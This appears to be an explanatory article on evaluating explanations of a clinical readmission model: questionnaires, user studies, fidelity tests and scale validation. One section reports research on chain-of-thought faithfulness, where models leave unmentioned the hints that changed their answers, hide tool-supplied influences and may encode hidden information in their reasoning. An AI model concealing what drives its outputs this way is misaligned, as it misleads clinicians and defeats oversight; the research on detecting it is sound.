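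None of the ten statements covers whether the person understood the explanation or whether the explanation is true. Display B could score 81 even if it described a different model. The statements also refer to "the system", so a clinician annoyed by a slow login may rate the display lower. This matters less when the hospital compares two displays in otherwise identical software, since the login is equally slow for both.

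Display B's lead may be partly due to its text format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, another method of scoring inputs, among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported better comprehension and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers accounted for format, Occlusion-1 kept an advantage only when its text was compared with SHAP charts, which suggests that people mostly preferred reading text. The hospital could check for this by also testing a version of display A with the weights written out in plain sentences.

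HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) notes that Brooke's original paper on the SUS reported no test of reliability or validity. Later researchers found high internal consistency, with an alpha of about 0.9. Holzinger and colleagues cite an analysis in which statements 4 and 10 formed a separate factor, learnability. If display A loses most of its points on those two statements, a short training session may be a better remedy than a new design.

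### Questionnaires written for explanations

Holzinger and colleagues adapted the format of the SUS to explanations to create the System Causability Scale. Their definition of causability follows ISO's definition of usability, with a specified level of causal understanding as the goal. The ten statements cover topics the SUS leaves out, including whether people understood the explanations in the context of their work, could change the level of detail, and found inconsistencies between explanations. People again answer from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the answers divided by 50.

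Under this scoring, the lowest possible score is 0.2, and someone who answers "neutral" throughout gets 0.6, which can look like a modest success. Agreement always counts in the explanation's favour, even with the statements that contain a "not". A clinician in a hurry who ticks "agree" ten times gives the explanation 0.8, whereas the same ten ticks on the SUS give a score of 50.

One statement, that the explanations helped the person "to understand causality", fits the readmission tool particularly poorly. If the model contains no information about causes, a clinician who strongly agrees has misunderstood the model, yet her answer raises the score.

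In the scale's first application, one doctor at the Ottawa Hospital used it to rate the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from inputs such as age, cholesterol and smoking. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. This example shows how the score is calculated, but one person's ratings aren't enough to establish that the scale measures what it should. Holzinger and colleagues also caution that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", so adding the ratings is questionable.

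Later applications have also been small. Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations of a Machine Learning Web-Based Tool*, used both scales on their own tool for predicting whether tongue cancer will return. Of the 16 people they invited, 11 answered, including eight cancer or machine-learning researchers. The average causability score was 0.74, or an average answer of 3.7, slightly below "agree". Alabi and colleagues took this as evidence of good explanations. They also treated some answers as evidence of fidelity, although respondents can't judge fidelity by looking at a screen.

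Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary. They dropped the statement that most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, because only about half of the experts considered it necessary. Five students then talked through the remaining nine statements. The work supports the wording of the Italian version, but Attanasio and Mortezapour leave its reliability to future studies.

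People use Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale to rate the explanation itself, including whether it has enough detail and helps them judge when to trust the tool. The question about trust is a good one for clinicians, though their answers may be wrong. Hoffman and colleagues had people judge which statements were essential and reported good internal consistency. Those checks support the scale as a measure of satisfaction, but don't show that satisfied people understand more or decide better. The scale is best suited to rating a single explanation, whereas the newer XAI Experience Quality scale covers a person's wider experience with a system's explanations.

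### Adding a clinical interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) used several of these questionnaires together in an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians, all of whom had experience prescribing blood products before surgery. Participants made decisions about short patient cases, saw a tool's advice, and could then revise their decisions. The tool showed its result alone, with a SHAP explanation, or with both a SHAP explanation and a clinical interpretation. Each participant used all three versions, in varying order.

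| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (SUS, 0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Explanation satisfaction (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Weight of advice | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |

All the measures rose with the clinical interpretation, but the answers to individual SUS statements suggest that it made the tool more appealing without making it much simpler to operate. About 70% of the 12-point rise came from four statements: clinicians were keener to use the tool often, felt more confident, and found it better integrated and less inconsistent. They also found it somewhat easier to use, but their ratings of how complex and cumbersome it was, and how much they had to learn, hardly changed.

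The first increase in satisfaction is partly due to the comparison itself, because people who see only a result have no explanation to be satisfied with. The rise in weight of advice shows that clinicians followed the tool more closely, which is an improvement only if the advice was better than their own first decision.

The averages hide some differences between groups. Among faculty, the most senior doctors, usability rose from 60.7 to 78.4 with SHAP, and then only to 78.9 with the clinical interpretation. Among residents, who are still training, it rose from 58.8 to 64.4 and then to 70.4, so they got most of the benefit of the added interpretation. In the surgical departments, trust and usability both rose significantly, but weight of advice did not. These groups were small, and the study may have missed an effect on weight of advice in the surgical departments, but people can like a tool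 more without using its advice much more.

The hospital can't use the study to choose between display A and display B. The clinical interpretation was added to the SHAP explanation, so nobody knows how clinicians would have rated it alone. In its own test, the hospital might reasonably add a third option, a chart with a short interpretation beneath it.

Explanations do not always improve ratings. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in health professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding when a tool's recommendation came with an explanation. Most already had a positive view of the recommendation alone. Those with less expertise tended to find the tool more helpful, even when it gave no explanation.

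### Do explanations improve decisions?

To measure usefulness, researchers give people a task with known answers and count how many they get right. The essential comparison is between people who see the AI's prediction with an explanation and people who see the same prediction without one. Comparing the first group with people who have no AI would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the prediction.

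In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found clear gains from explanations in two experiments. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a quality score from the AI, and half also saw a heatmap marking where the defect might be. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on defective and faultless boards, so that workers couldn't score well by approving every board. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. Workers with heatmaps caught 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the others, and took no longer.

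In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists with heatmaps correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy images, compared with about 68% for those without.

The two groups of experts improved in different ways. Factory workers with heatmaps were better at following correct predictions and at overruling wrong ones (96.9% against 86.4%). Radiologists with heatmaps followed more correct predictions but overruled only 50.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 57.7% among colleagues without heatmaps. The AI was wrong on only about five images in each experiment, so the figures for overruling are rough. Still, the radiologists' result resembles the hospital's invented reliance figures for display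 B.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found no improvement in people's decisions when an AI's predictions came with explanations. They recruited 300 people online and gave each 50 descriptions of real individuals. Half the participants judged whether each person had a high income, and the other half judged whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants worked without AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and a simple rule that explained it.

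On the income task, people in both AI groups did better than those working alone, but adding an explanation to the prediction made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. Explanations also didn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Of the 200 participants who had AI support, 14 were more accurate than the AI, and only four of those had seen explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could easily have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

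### The pooled effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. It compared groups using the standardised mean difference, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. People given predictions and explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52, a moderate effect. They outperformed people given predictions alone by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16.

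An effect of 0.09 is very small. It amounts to about one more correct answer in every hundred if individual accuracy varies as much as it did in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis with 14 papers, reported the same figure, but it was not statistically significant. Adding more data made the estimate more precise but no larger.

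The effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The advantage of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. Among types of explanation, feature-based ones had the largest estimate, at 0.11, and counterfactuals the smallest, at −0.02, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

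### Why some experiments find gains

The average combines results as different as Senoner's and Alufaisan's. The most plausible reason for the difference is that people could check the explanations in Senoner's study but not those in Alufaisan's. A heatmap points a factory worker to a corner of the circuit board, where she can see whether a component is missing. A rule about a defendant's age and previous offences may accurately explain the prediction, but it doesn't let the participant check whether the defendant reoffended.

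Haag suggests a related explanation from cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that matches the task. A heatmap marks locations, so it suits a search for a defect but might be of little use for a decision that depends on weighing a patient's history.

Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people online, who also improved with heatmaps, by 6.3 percentage points compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The AI's accuracy may also help explain why results differ between studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of studies of heatmaps and similar displays, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little influence. But accuracy alone can't explain the differences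 here, because the AI that helped the radiologists was about as accurate as the one in the income task, where explanations brought no significant gain.

Sample size also explains part of the disagreement. Alufaisan and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, with 50 people in each group. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.09 would take roughly 1,900 people per group. Their result therefore rules out a large benefit on those tasks but is compatible with Haag's average.

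Display A is somewhere between the heatmap and the rule. If it has a long bar for "number of medicines", the clinician can check the count against the patient's record, but she can't check there whether the patient will be back within a month. The chart is therefore most likely to help with predictions that rest on faulty or outdated data, and the hospital should include some of these in its test cases. Display B could help in the same way if its text named the entries to check.

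Past patients are convenient for such a test because the hospital knows who was readmitted. Once the tool is in use, outcomes become harder to interpret. If a high-risk rating prompts a clinician to arrange home visits and the patient stays well, the prediction will look wrong even though it helped the patient. The hospital would then do better to compare readmissions between wards that use different displays, or to have independent clinicians judge the discharge plans.

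An evaluation of a clinical AI tool should also repeat the measurement after a few months. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified only ten studies that told participants how well they were doing during the main task. Clinicians on a ward, however, eventually find out what happened to many of their patients. They may learn which of the tool's explanations to check more carefully, or they may stop reading them.

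## Checking that explanations are true of the system

Clinicians might give display B high ratings for understanding, trust and usability even if it listed the factors that doctors associate with readmission, regardless of which factors the model used. A prediction test might expose the problem, since people who believe a false explanation should predict the tool's output badly. But the hospital couldn't tell from a low score whether the explanation was false or merely hard to follow.

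Clinicians may not look for this kind of fault. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns when a patient is likely to deteriorate. They saw correct warnings with the main factors behind them, as computed by two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, while the second method left that sign out. The conflict didn't worry the clinicians much as long as the warning was right. That is reasonable for someone who is about to examine the patient anyway, but it means the hospital can't rely on its staff to report false explanations and needs someone to compare the explanations with the model.

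### Fidelity and stability

Before any study with users, Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking an explanation's fidelity, or faithfulness to the model, and its stability across similar cases.

To test stability, researchers need one measure of how alike two patients are and another of how alike their explanations are. If two patients get the same prediction and differ only by a day in hospital, display A should rank their inputs in nearly the same order. A simpler check is to run the explanation method twice on the same patient. Methods such as LIME use random sampling, so they can give different bars each time.

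High stability means little without fidelity, because a display that showed the same chart for every patient would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly, for example if the model treats patients differently once they turn 65.

### A deletion test, step by step

If display A's ranking is faithful, removing its top inputs should change the prediction more than removing other inputs. The model needs a value for every input, so the tester "removes" one by replacing it with a typical patient's value.

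In this invented example, the tool gives a patient a 62% risk of readmission, compared with 20% for a typical patient. The tester replaces the input that has the longest bar in display A, reruns the model and records the new risk. She then does the same for the inputs with the second- and third-longest bars. She repeats the test with the inputs mentioned in display B's text, and again with inputs drawn at random, averaging the random results over 100 draws.

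| Inputs replaced (invented figures) | Display A's order | Display B's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| One | 47% | 61% | 60% |
| Two | 38% | 59% | 58% |
| Three | 31% | 57% | 56% |

Replacing display A's top three inputs lowers the predicted risk by 31 points, compared with 6 for random inputs. Replacing the three named in display B lowers it by only 5, so for this patient the text is no better than a random choice at identifying what drove the prediction. The tester would need to average results over many patients before judging either display.

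Researchers often continue until they have replaced every input, then plot the whole curve. They may also run the test in reverse, starting from a typical patient and inserting the real values. For tables of data like hospital records, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score that compares the inputs' weights with how much the prediction changes when the tester alters those inputs. The score runs from 1, where the two agree completely, to −1, where the inputs with large weights mattered least.

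### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations pick out a set of inputs without ranking them. Two measures suit such explanations, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set them out formally. Applied to the readmission tool, they are:

comprehensiveness = risk with all inputs − risk without the named inputs

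sufficiency = risk with all inputs − risk with only the named inputs

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the prediction should change sharply when the inputs it names are removed. Despite the name, its sufficiency score should be low, because those inputs alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. In the invented example, display A's top three inputs have a comprehensiveness score of 31 points. If the tester keeps those inputs and replaces everything else, the risk is 51%, which is 11 points below the original prediction, so the sufficiency score is 11. Display B scores 5 for comprehensiveness and 37 for sufficiency.

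Here the two measures agree, but Shanklin and colleagues show that they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a different model starts from a risk of 20%. It adds 30 percentage points if a patient has had many admissions, many emergency visits or both, and 10 points for a long stay. A patient with all three gets 60%. One explanation includes only the admissions, and another only the long stay.

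| Input named (invented figures) | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many admissions | 60% | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| Long stay | 50% | 10 | 30% | 30 |

The explanation that names the long stay scores better on comprehensiveness, while the one that names the admissions scores better on sufficiency. Both measures are working correctly. The admissions alone account for most of the risk, but removing them doesn't change it because the emergency visits have the same effect.

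Shanklin and colleagues argue that an evaluator should choose between such measures based on what the explanation is supposed to tell people in that setting. A clinician who suspects that the admissions count is wrong wants to know whether correcting it would lower the risk. Comprehensiveness suits her question, and here the answer is no. Sufficiency would suit a colleague who wants to know whether the admissions alone were enough to put the patient at high risk.

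A third measure, infidelity, accounts for the length of the bars, which the other two do not. The tester changes several inputs by random amounts, uses the weights to calculate how far the prediction should move, and squares the difference between that and the actual movement. If display A's weights imply a fall of 8 points and the model's output falls by 5, the squared error is 9. The average squared error over many such changes should be low.

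### Patients who could not exist

The main objection to deletion tests is that they give the model inputs unlike its training data. If the tester replaces only the medicine count of a patient with heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, she may create a patient who has all three illnesses but takes hardly any medicines. The training data contains no such patients, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. A large fall in the prediction might then be due to the unusual combination, which would make it poor evidence of how much the medicine count mattered to the real patient's prediction.

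Comparing with random deletions helps a little, because those also produce strange patient records, but removing the most important inputs may produce stranger ones.

Testers can also choose more realistic replacements, such as values copied from similar patients. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the choice of replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore evaluates its methods with two kinds of replacement. A vendor that reports a single result should at least say which replacement it used, and the hospital should be wary if the vendor could have tried several and picked the best.

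A more drastic solution, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to retrain the model without the removed inputs. This avoids testing a model on patient records unlike those it was trained on, but the retrained model is not the one the hospital uses. If two inputs carry the same information, the retrained model can learn to use the remaining one, so the removed input will look unimportant even if the original model depended on it.

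The hospital could avoid artificial patients by comparing real ones, as Mayne and colleagues did with their counterfactual cases. If two past patients differ in only one or two inputs, display A's weights should help account for the difference between their predictions. But such close pairs become rare when a record has many inputs.

### A framework for medical devices

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, proposes a sequence of four criteria, including fidelity, and a scorecard for reporting them. The researchers tried the first three on a model that finds lesions in mammograms (breast X-rays). They used two methods, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, to produce heatmaps of the regions that influenced the model.

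| Criterion | How to measure it | Result for the mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compare explanations before and after small changes to the input | Heatmaps varied noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Compare the explanation with what experts consider relevant | Ablation-CAM did clearly better |
| Fidelity | Disturb the model or the highlighted inputs and see what changes | Ablation-CAM did better |
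| Usefulness | Compare clinicians' performance with and without the explanation | Not tested |

Lago and colleagues used a test set of 150 synthetic images, half of them with a single lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They measured plausibility by the overlap between the highlighted region and the lesion, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered together.

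They use "consistency" to mean stability. They measured it by lowering the radiation dose or rotating the image, then comparing the new heatmap with the original, after turning it back if the image had been rotated. One of their examples is a rotation of 50 degrees, which a mammogram would rarely undergo in practice, so the variation in that example is less relevant to everyday use than the variation with dose.

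One of Lago and colleagues' fidelity checks scrambles the model's parameters. If the heatmap stays the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the model learned. If it changes, that is only weak evidence in its favor, since a meaningless picture might change too. So they also covered the region that each method had highlighted most strongly. Both methods' heatmaps changed under these disturbances, but covering the region that Eigen-CAM highlighted had little effect on the model's accuracy, which suggests that the model hadn't depended much on that region.

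Another check applies the explanation method to a model whose workings are already known, such as a decision tree, so the tester can compare the explanation with the right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true weights for most models, so fidelity metrics usually show only how one method compares with another. However, a method that explains a small tree correctly may still fail on a large network.

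Lago and colleagues set no pass marks because they think each application needs its own. They check usefulness last to save money, since that check requires clinicians' time and the others can use existing data.

### When experts prefer the false explanation

Plausibility and fidelity can conflict because experts judge explanations by what they know about patients, not about the model. In an example from Lago and colleagues, a classifier relies on patient information in the background of the image, much like the cancer classifier that relied on the hospital's name. A heatmap highlighting that text would be faithful but seem implausible to experts, while one highlighting the tumour would seem plausible but hide the fault.

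The clinicians Rahman interviewed would probably have preferred the second heatmap. Twelve of the 14 indicated that they trust a tool more when it fits their own way of thinking. A senior doctor favoured one of the two methods because "it fits with my ground truth".

This makes the order of the framework's checks questionable. Lago and colleagues want plausibility checked before fidelity, and would let an explanation reach clinicians only if it passes both. They also write that the two need separate assessment, but in their order a tester might discard the faithful heatmap as implausible before finding out that it had exposed a broken model. Checking fidelity first would be safer. If a faithful explanation then looks wrong to experts, the hospital should investigate the model. It should reject an unfaithful explanation even if it looks right and clinicians like it.

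### Methods and metrics that disagree

Display A's bars depend on which method computes them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six methods on four benchmarks and found that leading methods often explain the same prediction differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlations were below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. (A correlation of 1 means two methods rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.) Of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 84% had met such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

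Some of this disagreement is harmless. SHAP's weights depend on the reference value. If one vendor's reference is the average patient and another's is a healthy 40-year-old, age may get a short bar in the first chart and a long one in the second, and both may be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes first checking that the two methods explain the same output with the same inputs, and then comparing settings such as the reference. A method that ranks the features differently on each run, even with fixed settings, is more worrying.

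Fidelity metrics also give conflicting results, which limits their use in settling such disputes. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR and most tests without retraining give inconsistent rankings depending on whether the tester removes the most or the least important inputs first, so a method that does well in one order can do badly in the other. The review also finds inconsistency across models, datasets and stages of training.

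Some methods also resemble the test used to score them. In the results the review presents, occlusion, which finds important regions by covering them up, generally scores well on fidelity, while Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's gradients (how much its output changes when the input changes slightly), often scores badly. A deletion test also covers up parts of the input, so occlusion may have an advantage that has little to do with how accurately it explains the model. The same could be true of Ablation-CAM, which removes parts of the model to see what they contribute.

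The hospital can limit these problems by fixing the metric, the replacement values and the order of removal before it sees any results. It will also learn more from a large difference, such as the invented one between displays A and B, than from one method's narrow lead over another.

### Does the written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

To check a language model's written reasoning, researchers plant a known influence and look for it in the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

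Each model answered a question normally, then answered it again with a hint towards a particular wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced the answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The models switched in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these and left out a likely cause of the answer in the rest.

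The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged hints claiming unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints claiming that the model had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. When Young used a keyword search backed up by a panel of three models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas the stricter judge required signs that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Comparisons between studies are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues, whom Young cites, had reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because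 the hints were more explicit.

Users often see only the final answer and its short justification, which can omit more than the reasoning does. Using a rough keyword count, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed the same experiment and found that, in 55.4% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. If a language model writes display B, the hospital should test the text that clinicians will read.

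Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short narrative can list everything that affected a computation. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. They also generated many responses to each question. With 16 responses from a small Gemma model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%. For hints hidden in data tags or visual markers, generating more responses made little difference to that chance.

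Silence about a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. An unmentioned hint could also work through the reasoning, for example as the subtle, accumulating bias that *Thought Branches* (2025) describes. But a clinician reads only one text, not 16. If it leaves out whatever changed the answer, it misleads her about that patient, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

Hints in exam questions also differ from the influences a model would encounter in a hospital. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic kind of influence. They gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. Some signs were plain summaries, while others were raw emails or notes from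 which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models stated this less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The gap between the message and tool conditions ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference in hidden influence for seven models and widened it for four. A readmission tool that reads patients' notes from a database resembles the tool condition, where models disclosed least.

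Planted hints may become less informative as models improve. Mayne and colleagues argue that stronger models are harder to sway, which leaves fewer influenced cases to examine. Hints also detect only one kind of failure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two others: the written reasoning may support a computation it doesn't describe, or it may carry information in a hidden code. Testers can look for the first by altering the reasoning and for the second by paraphrasing it, then checking whether performance drops. Training that penalises certain content in the reasoning can teach a model to leave that content out. Davies and Bearman found that, as of October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported a set of tests covering all three failures.

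To test display B, the hospital could take past patients' records, change one input in each until the tool's rating switches from low to high, and generate a new text. A faithful text should name the input that changed. The hospital also needs to count how often the text names that input when it made no difference. Otherwise, a text that mentions medicines for every patient would pass whenever medicines were the input that changed.

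## Building and validating a questionnaire

Even if display A passes its fidelity checks, the hospital still needs a questionnaire to find out what clinicians think of it. Testing whether the average score measures anything takes much longer than writing a dozen reasonable statements, which anyone can do in an afternoon. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides the work into nine steps, from defining the construct to comparing the scores with outside evidence.

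The XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) scale is a good example of these steps because its developers used them as a guide and published the results, including some awkward ones.

### Choosing the statements

In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure a person's whole encounter with an explainable system, such as a conversation in which a student asks a chatbot several questions about the courses it recommends. They define the quality of the experience as how far it satisfies the person's needs for explanation, and they divide it into four dimensions. Learning is how far the experience develops someone's knowledge, utility is how much it helps them complete their task, fulfilment is how well it supports the goals of explainable AI, and engagement is the quality of the interaction. Fulfilment is hard to tell apart from the overall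 definition of quality, so respondents are unlikely to separate the two.

Researchers next collect more statements than the scale will need, so that they can discard weak ones. Ideally, according to Rossberg and colleagues, they start with about three times as many. Wijekoon and colleagues took 33 statements from existing questionnaires, including all ten from the System Causability Scale, and wrote seven of their own about interaction. After merging duplicates, they had 32.

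Experts then judge whether each statement belongs in the questionnaire. Wijekoon and colleagues invited 38 specialists in explainable AI, and 13 took part. They looked at three sample experiences and rated every statement for relevance and clarity. A statement's content validity index is the share of experts who consider it relevant. The usual minimum is 0.78, which requires 11 of the 13 experts. Wijekoon and colleagues kept 18 statements, including four that only ten experts considered relevant. The average index for the 18 was 0.88, just short of their target of 0.90, and the experts agreed unanimously on only four statements.

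Keeping the borderline statements was probably wise. Of all the statements, one of these, "The experience provided answers to all of my explanation needs", is the closest to the scale's definition of quality, and it correlated most strongly with the total score in the later data.

The bigger loss was in engagement, where none of the pool's statements about asking for more detail, adjusting the level of detail or expressing one's needs was kept. The three remaining engagement statements ask whether the explanations were consistent, whether they came in good time and whether the experience "progressed sensibly". A patient could agree with all three after reading a well-written leaflet, though Wijekoon and colleagues had set out to measure interaction.

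Experts are also poor judges of how other people will read a statement. Researchers therefore interview members of the intended audience, who think aloud as they answer or put each statement into their own words, as in *The Family Involvement in Care Questionnaire* and in Schuff and colleagues' work on predictability. Wijekoon and colleagues describe no such interviews, though they reworded seven statements on the experts' advice. Interviews might have helped them with the statement that the explanations "were consistent", which a clinician could take to mean that the explanations agreed with one another, were similar for similar patients, or fitted what she already knew.

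Rossberg and colleagues were more thorough with their scale for rating a model's inputs. They interviewed six experts, held two focus groups with a total of five laypeople, and then collected comments on the wording from 89 more people. The most common complaints were about long statements and difficult vocabulary. The researchers simplified several statements and removed three, which left 28.

### Finding the factors and confirming them

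Once enough people have filled in the questionnaire, researchers can check whether the statements form the intended groups. They can use exploratory factor analysis to look for sets of statements whose answers rise and fall together, without specifying groups in advance. The method assumes that a hidden factor causes the answers in each set to vary together. A statement's loading measures how strongly it is related to a factor.

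Some of the patterns in any set of answers are due to chance. If researchers use the same answers to find a structure and to confirm it, they partly confirm these chance patterns. They therefore need a second sample for the confirmatory factor analysis.

Rossberg and colleagues split their 1,440 respondents in half. They used the first 720 to cut the 28 statements down to the final versions for numerical and categorical inputs, each with two factors. They used the other 720 to test that structure against a single factor. For numerical inputs, SRMR (the average mismatch between predicted and real correlations) was 0.034 with two factors and 0.185 with one. RMSEA was 0.092 with two factors, above the researchers' own limit of 0.08, but they argue that this index is unreliable for small models like theirs. They may be right, and the two-factor model is still clearly better, since RMSEA was 0.320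 with one factor.

Both halves came from the same online panel. The second half shows that the structure found in the first 720 people's answers wasn't due to chance, but hospital patients' answers might still have a different structure.

The XEQ's developers surveyed 238 people, of whom 138 rated the course chatbot and 100 rated a tool for welfare applicants. An exploratory analysis of all 238 responses pointed to one dominant factor. The developers then fitted their four-dimension model to the same responses and found that every statement had a loading above 0.5 on its assigned dimension. They concluded that the scale measures one overarching quality with four dimensions beneath it.

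The evidence supports the overarching quality, but we can learn little from it about the four dimensions. If one factor lies behind all 18 answers, the loadings will be high even if the researchers sort the statements into dimensions at random. To show that learning differs from fulfilment, they would need to compare how well the one-factor and four-factor models fit, as Rossberg and colleagues did, or show that the dimensions correlate only moderately with one another. Wijekoon and colleagues report neither. A hospital that uses the XEQ can have some confidence in the overall score, but shouldn't conclude much from a display scoring higher on learning than on utility.

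### How Cronbach's alpha works

Cronbach's alpha compares how much people's answers vary on each statement with how much their totals vary. For a questionnaire with *k* statements:

alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances ÷ variance of the totals)

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread around its average. In this invented example, five clinicians rate three statements about the readmission tool from 1 to 5.

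| Clinician (invented answers) | I understand its ratings | I trust its ratings | It is easy to use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 16.0 |

The statements' variances add up to 6, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 6/16), or about 0.94. If the answers to the three statements were uncorrelated, high answers to one would often be offset by low answers to another, so the totals would have a variance of only 6 and alpha would be 0. Here the totals have a variance of 16 because the same clinicians gave high answers to all three statements.

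Alpha is high (0.94) because the clinicians' answers to the three statements are strongly correlated. This suggests that the clinicians have one general opinion of the tool, which they express in all three answers. The high alpha therefore does not prove that the questionnaire reliably measures understanding, trust and usability.

With more statements, alpha can't even distinguish between one quality and several. If all the statements vary about equally, alpha depends only on their number and on the average correlation *r* between them:

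alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose a questionnaire has 12 statements, four each on understandability, trust and usability. Here are two patterns of answers it might produce.

| Pattern (invented figures) | Correlation within a group of four | Correlation between groups | Average correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general opinion | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Three fairly separate qualities | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

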